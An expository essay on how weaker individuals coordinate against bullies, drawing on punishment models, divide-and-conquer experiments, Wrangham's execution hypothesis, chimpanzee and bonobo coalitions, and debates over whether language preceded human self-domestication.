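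Common knowledge clearly made these people bolder, even though no one can think through an endless chain of who knows what others know. They may have followed two or three steps of the chain, or simply noticed that the announcement was public. Common knowledge was not essential, since nearly half took the risk without it. But the bakers did not risk a beating from the butchers, as people who act against a bully might. If only half of the nine people were willing to act against him, the risk would not be worth taking.

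### What makes a promise to punish believable

The discussion so far has assumed that people are honest about their willingness to act. But someone might promise to attack the bully while hoping that the others will do it without her. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) presents a model that includes this temptation. The punishers in the model target free riders rather than bullies, but they check whether they have a quorum before they act.

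Strangers come together in groups of 18. In the first period, each can signal, at some loss to herself, that she is willing to punish. They then choose whether to cooperate. Cooperating leaves the individual worse off but benefits the group by more than she loses. The punishers can then act against anyone who did not cooperate. Each punisher has a threshold, the number of *others* who must have signalled before she will take part. If her threshold is three, the quorum is four, including her. If too few people signal, she does nothing further and has lost only what she gave up to signal. Nobody signals in later periods, because people can go by whether the group punished last time.

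People who punish together each risk less than someone who punishes alone. In the main calculations, the expected loss to each punisher is a constant divided by the square of the number of punishers. Four people acting together would each expect to lose a sixteenth as much as a lone punisher, and a quarter as much in total. The researchers reason that a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone.

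The free-rider problem from the nine-person example also arises here. An individual does better as a punisher than as a non-punisher only if her group has exactly the quorum of punishers, because the others could not act without her. With fewer punishers, the effort she puts into signalling is wasted, and with more, she could have left the work to the others. Boyd and his colleagues found that punishers can still persist in a stable mixture with non-punishers if groups with exactly the quorum are common enough and cooperation in those groups is valuable enough.

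It is harder to explain how punishers could become common in the first place. When they are rare, they give something up to signal and usually find themselves alone. The researchers therefore allowed group members to be slightly related, with a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Punishers with a quorum of two, three or four could then spread from very small numbers if cooperation produced four times what members gave up for it, but not if it produced only twice as much as they gave up. A quorum of four out of 18 secured about two thirds of the gains that groups could reach with higher quorums.

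The model includes a "liar", who signals like a punisher, cooperates in the first period to avoid punishment, and then leaves the punishing to others. If signalling did not lower a player's payoff, liars would spread and signals would no longer show who intended to punish. Signalling must therefore lower the payoff by more than a liar can gain by setting off punishment without taking part. In the main calculations, it lowers the payoff by as much as punishing someone single-handed, which is a large loss for announcing an intention.

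In the model, this signal doesn't have to consist of words. Refusing an order in front of the bully would work, and so might the barking of the Yerkes chimpanzees, since each female who barked made herself known to an angry male. A whispered promise carries almost no risk for the speaker, so under the model there is little reason to believe it.

In practice, people may have reason to believe whispered promises. Those who live together for years can remember who broke one. Speaking against a violent man is also dangerous if the listener repeats it, so anyone who does it gives the listener some power over them. Fear of harsher punishment may therefore make people speak against the bully less often but make what they do say more believable.

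The model leaves out the bully's response. He could attack the first people who signalled, before they found out whether they had a quorum. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) is a later modelling paper whose title gives its finding. A bully is a defector who punishes others, so Boyd and his colleagues' account of how coordinated punishment began fits lazy hunters better than tyrants, though their point about the signal applies to both.

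### A leader who exploits one person at a time

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, studied a situation much closer to bullying. A leader can take from one or both of two responders. Each responder he takes from loses 6, but he gains only 3 and the rest is destroyed. The responders then choose separately whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if both make it, and it costs each challenger something whether or not it succeeds. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Person 1" and never mentioned leaders or resistance.

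Leaders who took from both responders usually failed. In the first ten periods, the two responders jointly resisted 69% of such attempts. Leaders soon switched to taking from one responder and giving 1 of the 3 units to the other, which Cason and Mui call divide-and-conquer. This method accounted for 95.5% of leaders' later transgressions. The tyrant in Freuchen's Arctic colony instead took the wives of two men, which gave both husbands a reason to want him dead.

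A responder who receives a share and cares only about her own earnings has no reason to resist, because she would be paying to lose that share. The victim therefore has no reason to believe her if she promises to resist. If everyone is like this, conversation should make no difference. But some people dislike seeing another person exploited and will pay to stop it if the victim is likely to resist too. They can use a message to tell the victim that they are willing to resist.

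To test this, Cason and Mui let responders in some sessions send each other one nonbinding message after the leader had moved, indicating whether they intended to challenge. The leader knew that they were communicating but could not see the messages. The study had 378 participants in six versions of the game with repeated encounters. For comparison, the researchers used 144 participants from earlier sessions in which the groups changed every period.

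When groups changed every period and no one could communicate, leaders exploited someone 92.5% of the time. Allowing messages lowered this rate to 75.3%. When the same three people stayed together for all 50 periods, the rate was 67.4% without messages and below 45% with them.

The message from the responder who was receiving a share mattered most. The victim's wish to resist was already obvious, but the victim could learn from the other responder's message whether resisting was worth trying. When that responder did not indicate that she would challenge, the two succeeded in resisting together at most 4% of the time. When both responders indicated that they would challenge, they succeeded between 48% and 70% of the time, depending on the version.

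Staying together also helped the leader, because he could remember who had opposed him. A responder who challenged him while receiving a share was more likely to become the next victim. Consider the eight-period games where the leader went on to exploit somebody in at least six periods. When the responder receiving a share had challenged alone in the first period, he switched to exploiting her in 8 of 9 such games. When both responders had resisted, he switched to exploiting her in 10 of 13, even though they had just defeated him. But resistance could also help the responders. In 30 other eight-period games, the leader tried divide-and-conquer at least once but left both responders alone in the last period and in at least half of the periods overall. In 26 of those games, the responder receiving a share had challenged him.

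To find out how much the fear of reprisal mattered, Cason and Mui ran a version of the eight-period game in which the responders' labels changed at random, so the leader could see that someone had challenged him but not who. The responders could not send messages, yet joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, and the responder receiving a share challenged the leader 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%. Privacy may therefore help people resist partly by hiding who they are, and not only by letting them talk.

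Most repeated versions of the experiment had only six independent sessions, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. In the eight-period groups, the drop in exploitation with messages was only marginally significant. Leaders could harm other players only by reducing their earnings. But *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same general pattern when each player was a small group. Resistance and exploitation were as common as with individual players, and communication again helped to deter leaders.

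### How much it helps to say more

A single message indicating "I will challenge" is more like a gesture or a call than a conversation. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) compared such restricted messages with free-form ones. Responders successfully resisted together 15% of the time with restricted messages and 58% when they could write what they liked. People who can chat also have more chances to state and restate their intentions, but the researchers attribute the improvement more to the free wording than to the repetition. Victims started writing sooner and wrote more vigorously, while responders who were receiving a share more often proposed giving in.

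*An experimental study on the effects of communication, credibility, and clustering* (2019) found an even larger contrast when eight people connected in a network played a difficult coordination game. Free chat was extremely effective, while messages that could only state an intended action had almost no effect. No player was exploiting the others, so the result is evidence about coordination in general.

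These two comparisons are the best experimental evidence here that language adds something to signalling. With words, a victim can explain to the other responder why she should care, point out that she may be the next victim, or answer her objections. The victim can also make a conditional offer ("I will if you will"), which is hard to express with a call such as a bark. The experiments do not show which of these made the difference. The 15% figure also does not indicate how well animals without language would do, because the participants had read instructions explaining what the buttons meant and had spent their lives among people who make promises.

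### Assurance and exposure

In the repeated games, leaders could not see the messages. In an earlier one-shot experiment, the same two economists tested both hidden and visible messages. Leaders left both responders alone in 7% of cases without communication and in 25% to 37% with it. Responders could learn from the messages that they had a partner. But when the leader could also see the messages, responders sent different ones, and leaders used them to choose whom to exploit.

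Cason and Mui conclude that leaders have a reason to make their subordinates' communication observable. They add that a ruler who relies on divide-and-conquer may want to suppress even nonpolitical gatherings, because people who attend them learn whom they can count on.

A meeting would give the nine people in the camp the best assurance, because each would hear the others promise and see that everyone else had heard too. It would also be the easiest thing for the bully to notice, since he only has to see that several people have left their hearths at once, and an informer could name everyone who came. Two people talking on a path attract less attention, and if one informs, he may be able to name only the other. But even after many such conversations, each person may still be unsure what the rest have agreed to.

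Sometimes people can avoid the choice. They may all be together already, carrying meat home or sitting around a fire. They can also reach an agreement in front of the target and act on it at once, as the chimpanzee females at Yerkes seemed about to do. The bully then learns of the coalition when its members do and has little time to respond. If they have to wait until he is asleep or away from his allies, he has until then to find out.

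## Planning an attack in the target's absence

Waiting to attack a bully gives him time to discover the plan, but it also lets the attackers choose a moment when he is alone, asleep or unarmed. Wrangham calls the most extreme use of this advantage targeted conspiratorial killing, in which a coalition agrees to kill a particular member of its own group and does so according to a plan. He argues that people can kill even the most formidable fighter this way at little risk to themselves, and that no other vertebrate is known to do it.

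### What the killers have to settle

Wrangham explains the role of language by describing what chimpanzees cannot do without it. A chimpanzee who wants a particular male dead cannot tell a companion this, explain why, or find out whether the companion wants the same. The two also cannot arrange to meet at a certain place and time to kill him.

Even choosing the target is an obstacle. Chimpanzees seem to set out deliberately to attack neighbouring groups. Males enter the neighbours' territory together, sniff the ground, stop to listen, and silently stalk a victim before they rush at him. According to Wrangham, they can do this without discussion because every outsider is a possible victim and all the raiders are on the same side. Within a group, however, a male who wants to attack the alpha would have to make clear whom he means, and he would not know who would side with whom.

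People can find this out by talking cautiously while the target is away. They can then agree on a time, a place and a method. A strong fighter can deal with three men who come one at a time, but his strength hardly matters if they arrive together while he sleeps. The planners can also decide who will strike and who will keep the target's brothers occupied.

Wrangham thinks weapons make such killings safer for the attackers but are not essential. Lions, wolves, spotted hyenas and chimpanzees can all kill adults of their own species with very little risk of injury when they attack in groups, and people have executed others by drowning them or throwing them off a precipice. Weapons may still affect how much planning people need. Drowning a strong man takes several people, but one archer can shoot him from ambush, so fewer people have to know when the attack will happen.

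Wrangham adds that killing a bully may be safer than punishing him more mildly, because a survivor can fight back, at once or later. The leaders in Cason and Mui's experiments similarly retaliated against responders who had just defeated them.

### How foragers carry out an execution

Wrangham reports that, in the most common pattern among hunter-gatherers, the group appoints an executioner in advance, typically one of the victim's kinsmen, and he kills by ambush. Sometimes the whole group attacks together. In other cases, one man kills a disliked person on his own initiative and the community approves afterwards.

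The community's agreement protects the killer. Without it, the others may conclude that he is dangerous too, and kill him. Choosing a kinsman of the victim averts revenge and probably also makes the killing easier, since a brother can come close without causing alarm and, having agreed to do the killing, will not defend the victim.

These patterns require different amounts of planning. Wrangham (2021), in *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*, notes that people may plan an execution in advance or justify it later, and that anyone from a lone adult to a united group may carry it out. A man who kills alone needs the others to accept what he has done, but they can discuss that after the victim is dead. He risks their disapproval unless he has heard enough gossip to guess what they will think. Language helps him either way, but only the delegated killing depends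 on people keeping an agreement secret from the intended victim.

No one knows how often each pattern occurred, and people who recounted a killing long afterwards may have described an improvised one as a deliberate decision by the whole camp.

### Thirteen attacks among chimpanzees

In a 2018 passage that Wrangham quotes, Boehm wrote that among both chimpanzees and humans, bullies "are singled out for lethal attacks". If chimpanzees do this, planning in words cannot be what makes human executions possible. Boehm also thought it very likely that the apelike ancestors of humans had ganged up on individuals they disliked and removed them from the group, temporarily or for good.

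Boehm had collected 13 severe attacks by gangs of chimpanzees on adult males of their own group. Wrangham went through the same 13 and came to the opposite conclusion. Seven of the victims died at once or within days. The other six survived with a lower rank, some of them after a long time alone. Wrangham compared these attacks with raids on neighbouring groups, which he considers proactive:

| | Attacks within the group | Attacks on neighbours |
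|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | No reports of stalking or other hunting behaviour | Raiders listen, sniff the ground and stalk |
| Who joined whom | Victim joined the attackers in 4 of the 5 cases seen from the start | Attackers go to the victim |
| Delay after meeting | From at least 2 to at least 11 minutes in 3 of 5 timed cases | None |
| Number of attackers | Five or fewer in more than half of 11 attacks | Six or more in 9 of 10 lethal attacks on adult males |
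| Resistance | Attackers suffered injuries in 3 cases, and others defended the victim in 2 | Victim has no defenders and can hardly fight back |
| Duration | On and off, for more than 2 hours in the longest case | 10 to 20 minutes |

Of the attacks seen from the start, only one involved a gang coming to the victim, who was Pimu, the alpha male of a group at Mahale in Tanzania. Pimu was grooming with a rival, Primus, when he bit Primus on the hand for no obvious reason. Primus bit him in the face, and they began a loud fight that two other males tried to break up. Nine minutes after it started, Primus had gone and Pimu was wounded. Four more males, led by Alofu, then arrived and immediately attacked Pimu. They attacked him intermittently for more than two hours, although two males defended him to some extent. Pimu died and Alofu became alpha.

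Alofu had apparently heard the fight and come to take advantage of it. He needed no plan, because any male in earshot could tell from the noise that Pimu was in trouble and where to find him. But unlike people, who can arrange such an opportunity, he had to wait for one.

Wrangham argues, mainly from who won these fights, that the gangs did not single out bullies. The alpha is always the worst bully in a chimpanzee group, since he forces all the others to signal their submission frequently. If gangs singled out bullies, alphas should be their most common victims. Wrangham counts six attacks in which the alpha was among the attackers and three in which the alpha was the victim, although elsewhere in the article he credits alphas with seven wins. Of the three alphas who lost, Pimu died, and Ferdinand and Frodo lost their rank. Whoever was alpha after an attack had always led it. The other attackers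 seem to have backed the likely winner, so each attack either kept a bully in place or replaced him with another.

This is a small sample. Even if the five attacks seen from the start were selected at random, four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 28% and 99%. It is also unclear how much the victims' approaching their attackers counts against planning, because the victim of an ambush does that too. The delays are better evidence against planning, since attackers lying in wait would hardly have let a victim sit with them for several minutes first. But a quick, silent ambush is the kind of attack that observers would be most likely to miss. In three of the 13 cases they saw only the aftermath, and in one of those it is not certain that chimpanzees killed the victim.

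Another objection to the count of alphas is that a group has only one. If a group had ten adult males and gangs chose their victims at random, the alpha would be the victim about one time in ten. The actual count, three in nine or ten, is higher, so alphas may run a higher risk than other males. At least two of the seven dead had also been alphas earlier in their lives. Wrangham himself says that attacks can start when a resented aggressor is physically weak or already losing a fight.

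Boehm may therefore be right that chimpanzees are more willing to attack a male who has bullied them. But the 13 cases show no sign that the chimpanzees arranged the time or place of an attack, and his reading does not explain why another alpha always takes over afterwards. Wrangham has the stronger argument on the central question of whether chimpanzees use these attacks to prevent domination.

Wrangham also points out that among most mammals, removing an alpha only improves a subordinate's chance of replacing him. Most subordinates will never become alpha, so they have little reason to risk injury for that chance. They gain much more if they can abolish the position and share power. The attackers would then have to stay united after the killing and stop the next ambitious male, who may be one of them. Language may be as useful for this as for the attack.

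### What female bonobos achieve without a plan

Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, provide a harder test of the claim that weaker individuals need language to restrain stronger ones. Males are larger than females, yet females often get their way by joining forces. Tokuyama and Furuichi (2016), in *Do friends help each other?*, studied these coalitions at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They note that frequent female coalitions are otherwise found almost exclusively in species whose females stay in the group where they were born and typically side with their kin. Female bonobos usually leave their birth group, so most of their allies are unrelated to them.

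*Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 yearly records from six wild communities. Males submitted to females in 61% of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes. Five of the communities also had detailed records of female coalitions, 85% of which targeted males. Such coalitions formed between about once every 11 observation days and once every 204, depending on the community.

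In the communities and years with more female coalitions, females won more of their individual conflicts with males and outranked more males. Surbeck and colleagues found no support for two other explanations: the proportion of males in the community, and how often several females showed signs of fertility at once. Their result is a correlation across 15 yearly records, and its statistical strength depended on how they specified the model. Females who already dominate males may also be quicker to gang up on them. Still, a male who has faced several angry females before has good reason to give way to one alone.

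These coalitions rarely do serious physical harm. Of 57 female attacks on males in two communities between 2016 and 2018, one caused an injury and another may have. But the attacked males sometimes stay away from the community for days or weeks afterwards, so the females can impose something like a brief exile without having discussed it.

Female bonobos can attack a male together without a plan because they usually respond to something he has just done. At Wamba, coalitions mostly formed after a male had been aggressive towards an adult female. At two other sites they mostly followed aggression towards the females' offspring, though observers often could not identify any trigger. Other bonobos then join the attack. Males join in 28% of cases and trail behind the leading females. Each newcomer can see how many others have joined, so the group can gather enough attackers in front of the target.

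An attack in February 2025 at LuiKotale, also in the Democratic Republic of Congo, was far more violent. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues, 2025) describes an assault by resident females on an adult male while almost the whole group was present. According to Live Science's *A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet*, five females beat, stamped on and bit a 19-year-old male called Hugo for about half an hour. He lost several toes and part of an ear. He walked away but then went missing, and Sonya Pashchevskaya, who led the study, believes he died. Nahoko Tokuyama, who was not involved in the study, cautions that he may still be alive, because male bonobos sometimes spend months alone before returning.

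Two days earlier, Pashchevskaya had seen Hugo try to grab the infant of one of the attackers. If the females were retaliating for this, they had sustained a shared hostility for two days without language. But the researchers arrived a few minutes after the attack began, so Hugo may have done something else just before it. There is no evidence that the five had agreed on anything beforehand. Bonobos half a kilometre away heard screams and ran towards them, which suggests that a call can gather a crowd quickly, although the target hears it too.

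Nobody helped Hugo, and Pashchevskaya and colleagues report that the bystanders included some of his close maternal kin. A target can therefore be left without allies for reasons other than secrecy. Hugo's relatives may have judged that he was too badly outnumbered, or they may not have been on his side.

Female coalitions do not abolish rank, even where they are frequent. In every community that Surbeck and colleagues studied, a male held the top position in at least some years, and a female held it in only 7 of the 15 yearly records with detailed data. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, by Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, reports that male bonobos at Kokolopori were less aggressive towards females than male chimpanzees at Gombe were, but more aggressive towards each other. The more aggressive males also had more mating success. Females may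 therefore protect themselves and their young while leaving an aggressive male well placed to dominate other males. Among foragers, by contrast, Wrangham finds no consistent evidence that women form coalitions to control aggressive men; other men restrain would-be despots.

Bonobo coalitions sometimes also attack the weak. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes how, in August 2024, members of one Kokolopori community ganged up on Rose, a low-ranking female from another. They carried off her infant, who died the next day.

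Female bonobos are nevertheless strong evidence against the claim that weaker individuals can restrain stronger ones only by talking. The barking females at Yerkes stopped a single assault, whereas female bonobos' influence on males lasts from one conflict to the next. Wrangham can accept this, and he himself cites these coalitions as the reason that males who are aggressive to females do not prosper. None of these reports describes bonobos choosing a male who is causing no trouble at the moment and arranging to attack him later, which is the ability he attributes to language.

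### Surprise and the bully's allies

Wrangham assumes that subordinates always benefit from killing an alpha if they can do it with little harm to themselves and he has no chance to gather allies, but he acknowledges that this still lacks a formal model. In some models, subordinates can be better off with an alpha who contributes to joint efforts, as a strong man might by defending the camp. Another model, by Sergey Gavrilets, shows coalitions taking resources from alphas, but its helpers join fights that have already started and suffer relatively great harm by doing so. Neither result establishes when subordinates would benefit from a planned killing.

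The assumption about allies matters most, because a planned killing carries little risk for the attackers only if the target is unprepared. Once he learns of the plan, he can leave the camp, keep his weapons beside him or call in his kin. He can also attack the conspirators one at a time before they assemble, or win one of them over with a gift. Two others defended Pimu, and Frodo's mother fought for Frodo, although neither male had any warning. With a day's notice, a man can use language to warn his relatives and ask them to sit up with him. The killers would then face a fight between two factions, which Boehm thought groups tried to avoid by reaching near-unanimity first.

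Suppose, as in the camp of nine, that each attacker should join only if the chance of success is above 0.75. Suppose also that an attack succeeds with probability 0.95 if it surprises the target, but 0.30 if he has found out about the plan. If p is the chance that he has found out, the overall chance of success is 0.95(1 − p) + 0.30p, or 0.95 − 0.65p. This exceeds 0.75 only when p is below about 0.31. The attackers can therefore accept some risk of a leak, but should call off the plan well before discovery becomes more likely than not.

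The risk of a leak limits how many people the plotters can tell. If each person who knows the plan has an independent 5% chance of giving it away, no more than seven people can know for the attack to be worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the limit is three. At 5%, a plan known to 20 people would leak 64% of the time.

The killers therefore want the whole camp's approval, so that nobody avenges the victim or treats them as murderers, but every additional person they consult might warn him. They can reduce this risk by discussing the man's behaviour widely and telling only a few people about the plan. Twenty people may agree over several weeks that he has become unbearable and that nobody would mourn him, while only two know that his cousin will shoot him on tomorrow's hunt. Keeping the plan secret is easy if they delegate the killing to one kinsman. If the camp approves the killing only afterwards,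 nobody except the killer has to know anything in advance.

How well the target can protect himself also depends on what he learns. A bully who hears that people hate him may become more careful, but he still has to sleep, hunt and turn his back on others, and he cannot always keep his allies around him. If he learns the day and the place, he needs to be ready only once. The conspirators therefore most need to keep the time, the place and the killer's name private, and they can wait to settle these details until shortly before the attack.

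Surprise also helps the killers less if the target has loyal followers. Wrangham observes that human leaders, unlike alpha chimpanzees, owe their power to the strength of their coalitions rather than to winning one-on-one fights. Killing a solitary bully removes the whole danger, but men who ambush a leader with twenty armed followers still have to deal with the followers, who will be looking for the killers.

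## Whether language came before leveling coalitions

The foragers whom ethnographers have seen restraining bullies all had language already, so researchers cannot tell from their behaviour whether people needed language to begin forming such coalitions. They have turned instead to fossils, genes, artefacts and other animals. Some think language came first and allowed people to kill bullies by agreement. Others think people first became less aggressive, or first formed coalitions, and that language could develop only afterwards.

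### Signs of a tamer species

Most of these accounts rely on the idea that humans domesticated themselves. Wrangham defines self-domestication as a species becoming less prone to reactive aggression without another species breeding it for tameness. Domesticated mammals also tend to share traits such as short faces, small teeth, floppy ears and white patches, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. When Dmitri Belyaev bred silver foxes and mink for docility alone, features of the syndrome appeared. Similar features in fossils may therefore be a sign that a wild species became more docile.

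The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old. Wrangham points out that they have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. Later members of the species also had lighter bodies, and male and female skeletons became more alike. He infers that selection against reactive aggression began shortly before 300,000 years ago, which leaves time for about 12,000 generations.

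There is also some genetic evidence. The neural crest is a group of embryonic cells that helps form many parts of the body, and one theory is that breeding for tameness reduces the number of these cells or slows their migration. Wrangham reports that Zanella and colleagues linked lower activity of a single gene, BAZ1B, to slower formation and migration of these cells in *Homo sapiens* than in Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct relatives that show no anatomical signs of self-domestication.

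None of this measures how often people fought. One comparison found head injuries in about 5% of skulls from both Neanderthals and early modern humans. But some of the injuries may have come from hunting, and the lighter skulls of *Homo sapiens* may have broken more easily, so the comparison does not show how often either group fought.

The syndrome is also disputed. Tameness is its only trait found in all domesticated mammals and birds, and *Did Dog Domestication Contribute to Language Evolution?* notes that researchers disagree about whether domestication always produces the syndrome. In humans, one of the usual signs, a smaller braincase, appeared only in the last 30,000 years. Wrangham concedes that the human traits could be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression, and that people may have become less aggressive much earlier, before *Homo sapiens* existed. If so, there is no reason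 to look for a cause shortly before 300,000 years ago, and the fossils no longer help show whether language or coalitions came first.

### Language first

In Wrangham's account, language allowed weaker men to plan together to kill a domineering one. Men who reacted violently to every challenge were then more likely to die young and leave fewer children. Those who planned the killings survived, so the capacity for proactive aggression did not decline. This would explain why people are so calm with each other day to day yet so capable of deliberate violence.

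Wrangham thinks any account of self-domestication must explain why the best fighters stopped having the most offspring, and why this happened only in *Homo sapiens*. He rejects several rival accounts because they fail to explain the first point. Even if women preferred gentle men, or hunters preferred generous partners, a strong enough man could still take mates and food by force unless a coalition stopped him.

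The anthropologist Camilla Power doubts that people planned enough killings to have this effect. In her review of Wrangham's *The Goodness Paradox*, Power (2019) cites Richard Lee's record of 25 killings in 50 years among the Ju/'hoansi. Only five were premeditated sneak attacks, or one every ten years. She thinks everyday choices about mates and childcare would have had much more influence.

But even weak selection can have a large effect over 12,000 generations. Suppose half of a population inherits a disposition to violent outbursts, and people who have it leave 0.1% fewer surviving children on average. After 12,000 generations, there would be only about one of them for every 160,000 people without it. The 0.1% has to be a net loss, though, and a bully who fathers many children before his neighbours kill him may still leave more than they do. Wrangham acknowledges that researchers have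 yet to test whether executions were frequent enough. Lee's count cannot settle this because, on Wrangham's theory, the Ju/'hoansi descend from people whom this selection had already made less violent, so they may have had fewer bullies to kill.

A more serious problem is explaining why language became good enough for conspiracy. For Wrangham's hypothesis to work, this had to happen before self-domestication began, and in the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* but not in Neanderthals or Denisovans. Wrangham knows of no explanation. He suggests that the simplest possibility is that language improved for reasons unrelated to the control of aggression. He accepts that if language improved only after self-domestication had begun, something else must have started the process.

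### A calmer temperament first

Thomas and Kirby (2018), in *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, argue for the reverse order. They argue that a language acquires structure as one generation learns it from another, so people did not need to evolve genes for grammar. In one experiment, participants learned random names for half of a set of coloured shapes and then had to name the whole set. The next participants learned from those answers, and so on. The language became easier to learn, but only because people started using the same word for several shapes. When participants in later experiments also had to use the language to communicate, they developed words whose parts stood for parts of the meaning.

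If culture can produce grammar in this way, biological evolution had to supply only what people needed to get started. Thomas and Kirby identify two requirements, the ability to learn signals from others and to recognise when somebody is trying to communicate. They find a parallel to each in a domesticated animal. Breeders in Japan have selected the Bengalese finch for its white plumage over 250 years without paying attention to its song, yet the song has come to be passed on much more through learning. Dogs are unusually good at recognising when a gesture is meant to communicate something. Self-domestication may have had similar effects on people.

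These parallels also show that language required much more than domestication. Nobody has detected any meaning in the finch's song, and dogs do not talk. Bonobos are an even closer comparison, because Wrangham and his colleagues consider them self-domesticated too. They suggest that bonobos' ancestors lived where there were no gorillas, so they could eat the foods that gorillas eat elsewhere. More food would have allowed females to stay together and form coalitions, which made it harder for aggressive males to reproduce. Nobody has devised a test of this history, but if it is right, coalitions without language can start self-domestication, which does not necessarily lead to language.

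*The gradual coevolution of syntactic combinatorics and categorization* lists other proposed causes for the human case: life in larger communities, shared parenting, changes in foraging, harsh glacial climates and moves into new environments. Each could have made tolerance more useful, but Wrangham's objection applies here too, since a strong man could exploit tolerant neighbours unless they combined against him.

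The linguists Progovac and Benítez-Burraco (2019), in *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior*, propose that people gradually replaced blows with insults. They consider compounds such as "cry-baby" and "kill-joy" close to the earliest grammar, since each joins just two words. A man who could humiliate a rival with such a compound could compete for status and mates without a fight. As fights became rarer, people spent more time together and developed more complex languages. In their chronology, self-domestication was only beginning before 200,000 years ago, and insults replaced much physical aggression between 200,000 and 50,000 years ago. They think language in this period was still too simple to support proactive aggression, which would rule out Wrangham's conspiracies.

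But an insult can also start a fight. For this reason, Ju/'hoansi men left it to women to criticise other men's sexual misconduct. If a weaker man could safely insult a stronger one, something must already have restrained the stronger man, and neighbours' readiness to intervene is an obvious candidate.

Progovac and Benítez-Burraco also give little reason to think that a conspiracy requires complex grammar. Chimpanzees carry out proactive aggression in raids without language, and two people who already knew a man in their camp and the camp itself well could plan much of a plot against him in short phrases. Benítez-Burraco (2025), in *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*, reports that the languages of small, close-knit communities with a lot of shared knowledge usually have simpler syntax. Wrangham's hypothesis may therefore require less sophisticated language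 than he supposes, which would make it easier to explain how language came before leveling coalitions.

### Trust before words

The anthropologist Chris Knight thinks language could not have developed until people had brought bullies under control. His argument in *Language co-evolved with the rule of law* (2007) starts from the fact that words take almost no effort to produce. Animals often have conflicting interests, so they do best to ignore signals that are easy to fake. Chimpanzee calls are believable because they are closely tied to the caller's physical and emotional state.

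Knight illustrates the problem with two captive chimpanzees, Booee and Bruno, whose trainers had taught them some American Sign Language. When one signed to ask for the other's fruit, the other generally ran off with it. Both understood enough to use the signs, but neither would do anything for the other, so signing to each other was pointless. Knight compares language to the indicators on a car, which are useful only while drivers respect the rules of the road. If the traffic lights fail and everyone pushes forward, drivers have to nudge their way through with the whole vehicle.

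In Knight's account, women first established the necessary rules. Brains began to grow much larger about half a million years ago, and mothers needed more help to feed their children. A dominant male could do better by leaving a pregnant partner for a fertile woman, so women formed alliances against such men and used shared body paint and ritual to hide which of them were fertile. These alliances grew into a coalition of the whole community that could enforce rules, and only then could people rely on each other's words. Knight and Power (2011), in *Social Conditions for the Evolutionary Emergence of Language*, claim that even the simplest language could not evolve below some threshold of cooperation and trust. Power objects that Wrangham never explains how language could emerge among people intimidated by a bully.

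Knight also criticises Boehm for leaving sex out of his account, and for not explaining how a coalition could include everyone when coalitions normally form against somebody. Knight's version gives the first members a shared reason to unite. Power also cites modern examples, such as BaYaka women in the Congo, who run in with sticks to beat a man when they hear him attacking a neighbour. The women have language, but a scream is enough to bring them. Their response counts against Wrangham's statement that there is no consistent evidence of forager women forming coalitions to control aggressive men.

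The archaeological evidence for ritual is weaker. Knight predicts that women would have used blood-red cosmetics, and the first known use of ochre, a mineral pigment that is often red, dates from around 300,000 years ago. The date fits his theory, but archaeologists cannot tell from ochre alone who used it or what for.

Knight's argument about trust is stronger for a language shared by a whole community than for communication between two allies. He allows that apes may develop low-effort gestures where mutual trust is high. Two people whom the same man has beaten have good reason to believe each other about him, even if they would lie about food. They could develop a few reliable signals, and perhaps use them to plan, long before their community had general rules. In *Wild Voices*, Knight and Lewis (2017) suggest another origin for flexible calls, in which early humans first used them to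 deceive predators and keep them away, and so did not have to overcome the suspicion of human listeners.

### Weapons, ostracism and the dates

Paul Bingham, and separately Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Boehm, treated weapons as the main factor because they make it easier for weaker men to kill a dominant one. Wrangham objects that weapons appeared at the wrong time. Hartmut Thieme reported in 1997 that throwing spears from Schöningen in Germany were at least 400,000 years old. The earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. Neanderthals also seem to have used lethal weapons without becoming self-domesticated.

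The Neanderthal comparison is the better objection. The argument from timing depends on the date of the Schöningen spears and would be weaker if they were much younger, though evidence of hunting suggests that people had dangerous weapons even earlier. Neither objection rules out that language could make killing a bully safe only once people had spears.

Lorenzo Del Savio and Matteo Mameli argue instead that people used language to ostracise aggressive individuals so effectively that those individuals left fewer descendants. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that ostracism can do this without the threat of execution. The Batek escaped belligerent men by deserting them, but this does not show that the deserted men had fewer children. Both sides agree that language came before self-domestication, so their dispute is about how people used it.

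Estimates of when language emerged vary widely. Progovac and Benítez-Burraco contrast Noam Chomsky and his colleagues, who think it appeared suddenly and recently, with Dan Dediu and his colleagues, who trace it to an ancestor that modern humans shared with Neanderthals.

| Approximate years ago | Evidence or proposal |
|---|---|
| 500,000 to 400,000 | Language already exists, according to Dediu and colleagues |
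| At least 400,000 | Throwing spears at Schöningen, by Thieme's date |
| 315,000 | Jebel Irhoud fossils, the earliest with signs of self-domestication |
| 200,000 to 50,000 | Insults replace much physical aggression, according to Progovac and Benítez-Burraco |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | Language appears suddenly, according to Chomsky and colleagues |
| 70,000 to 60,000 | Earliest known arrows |

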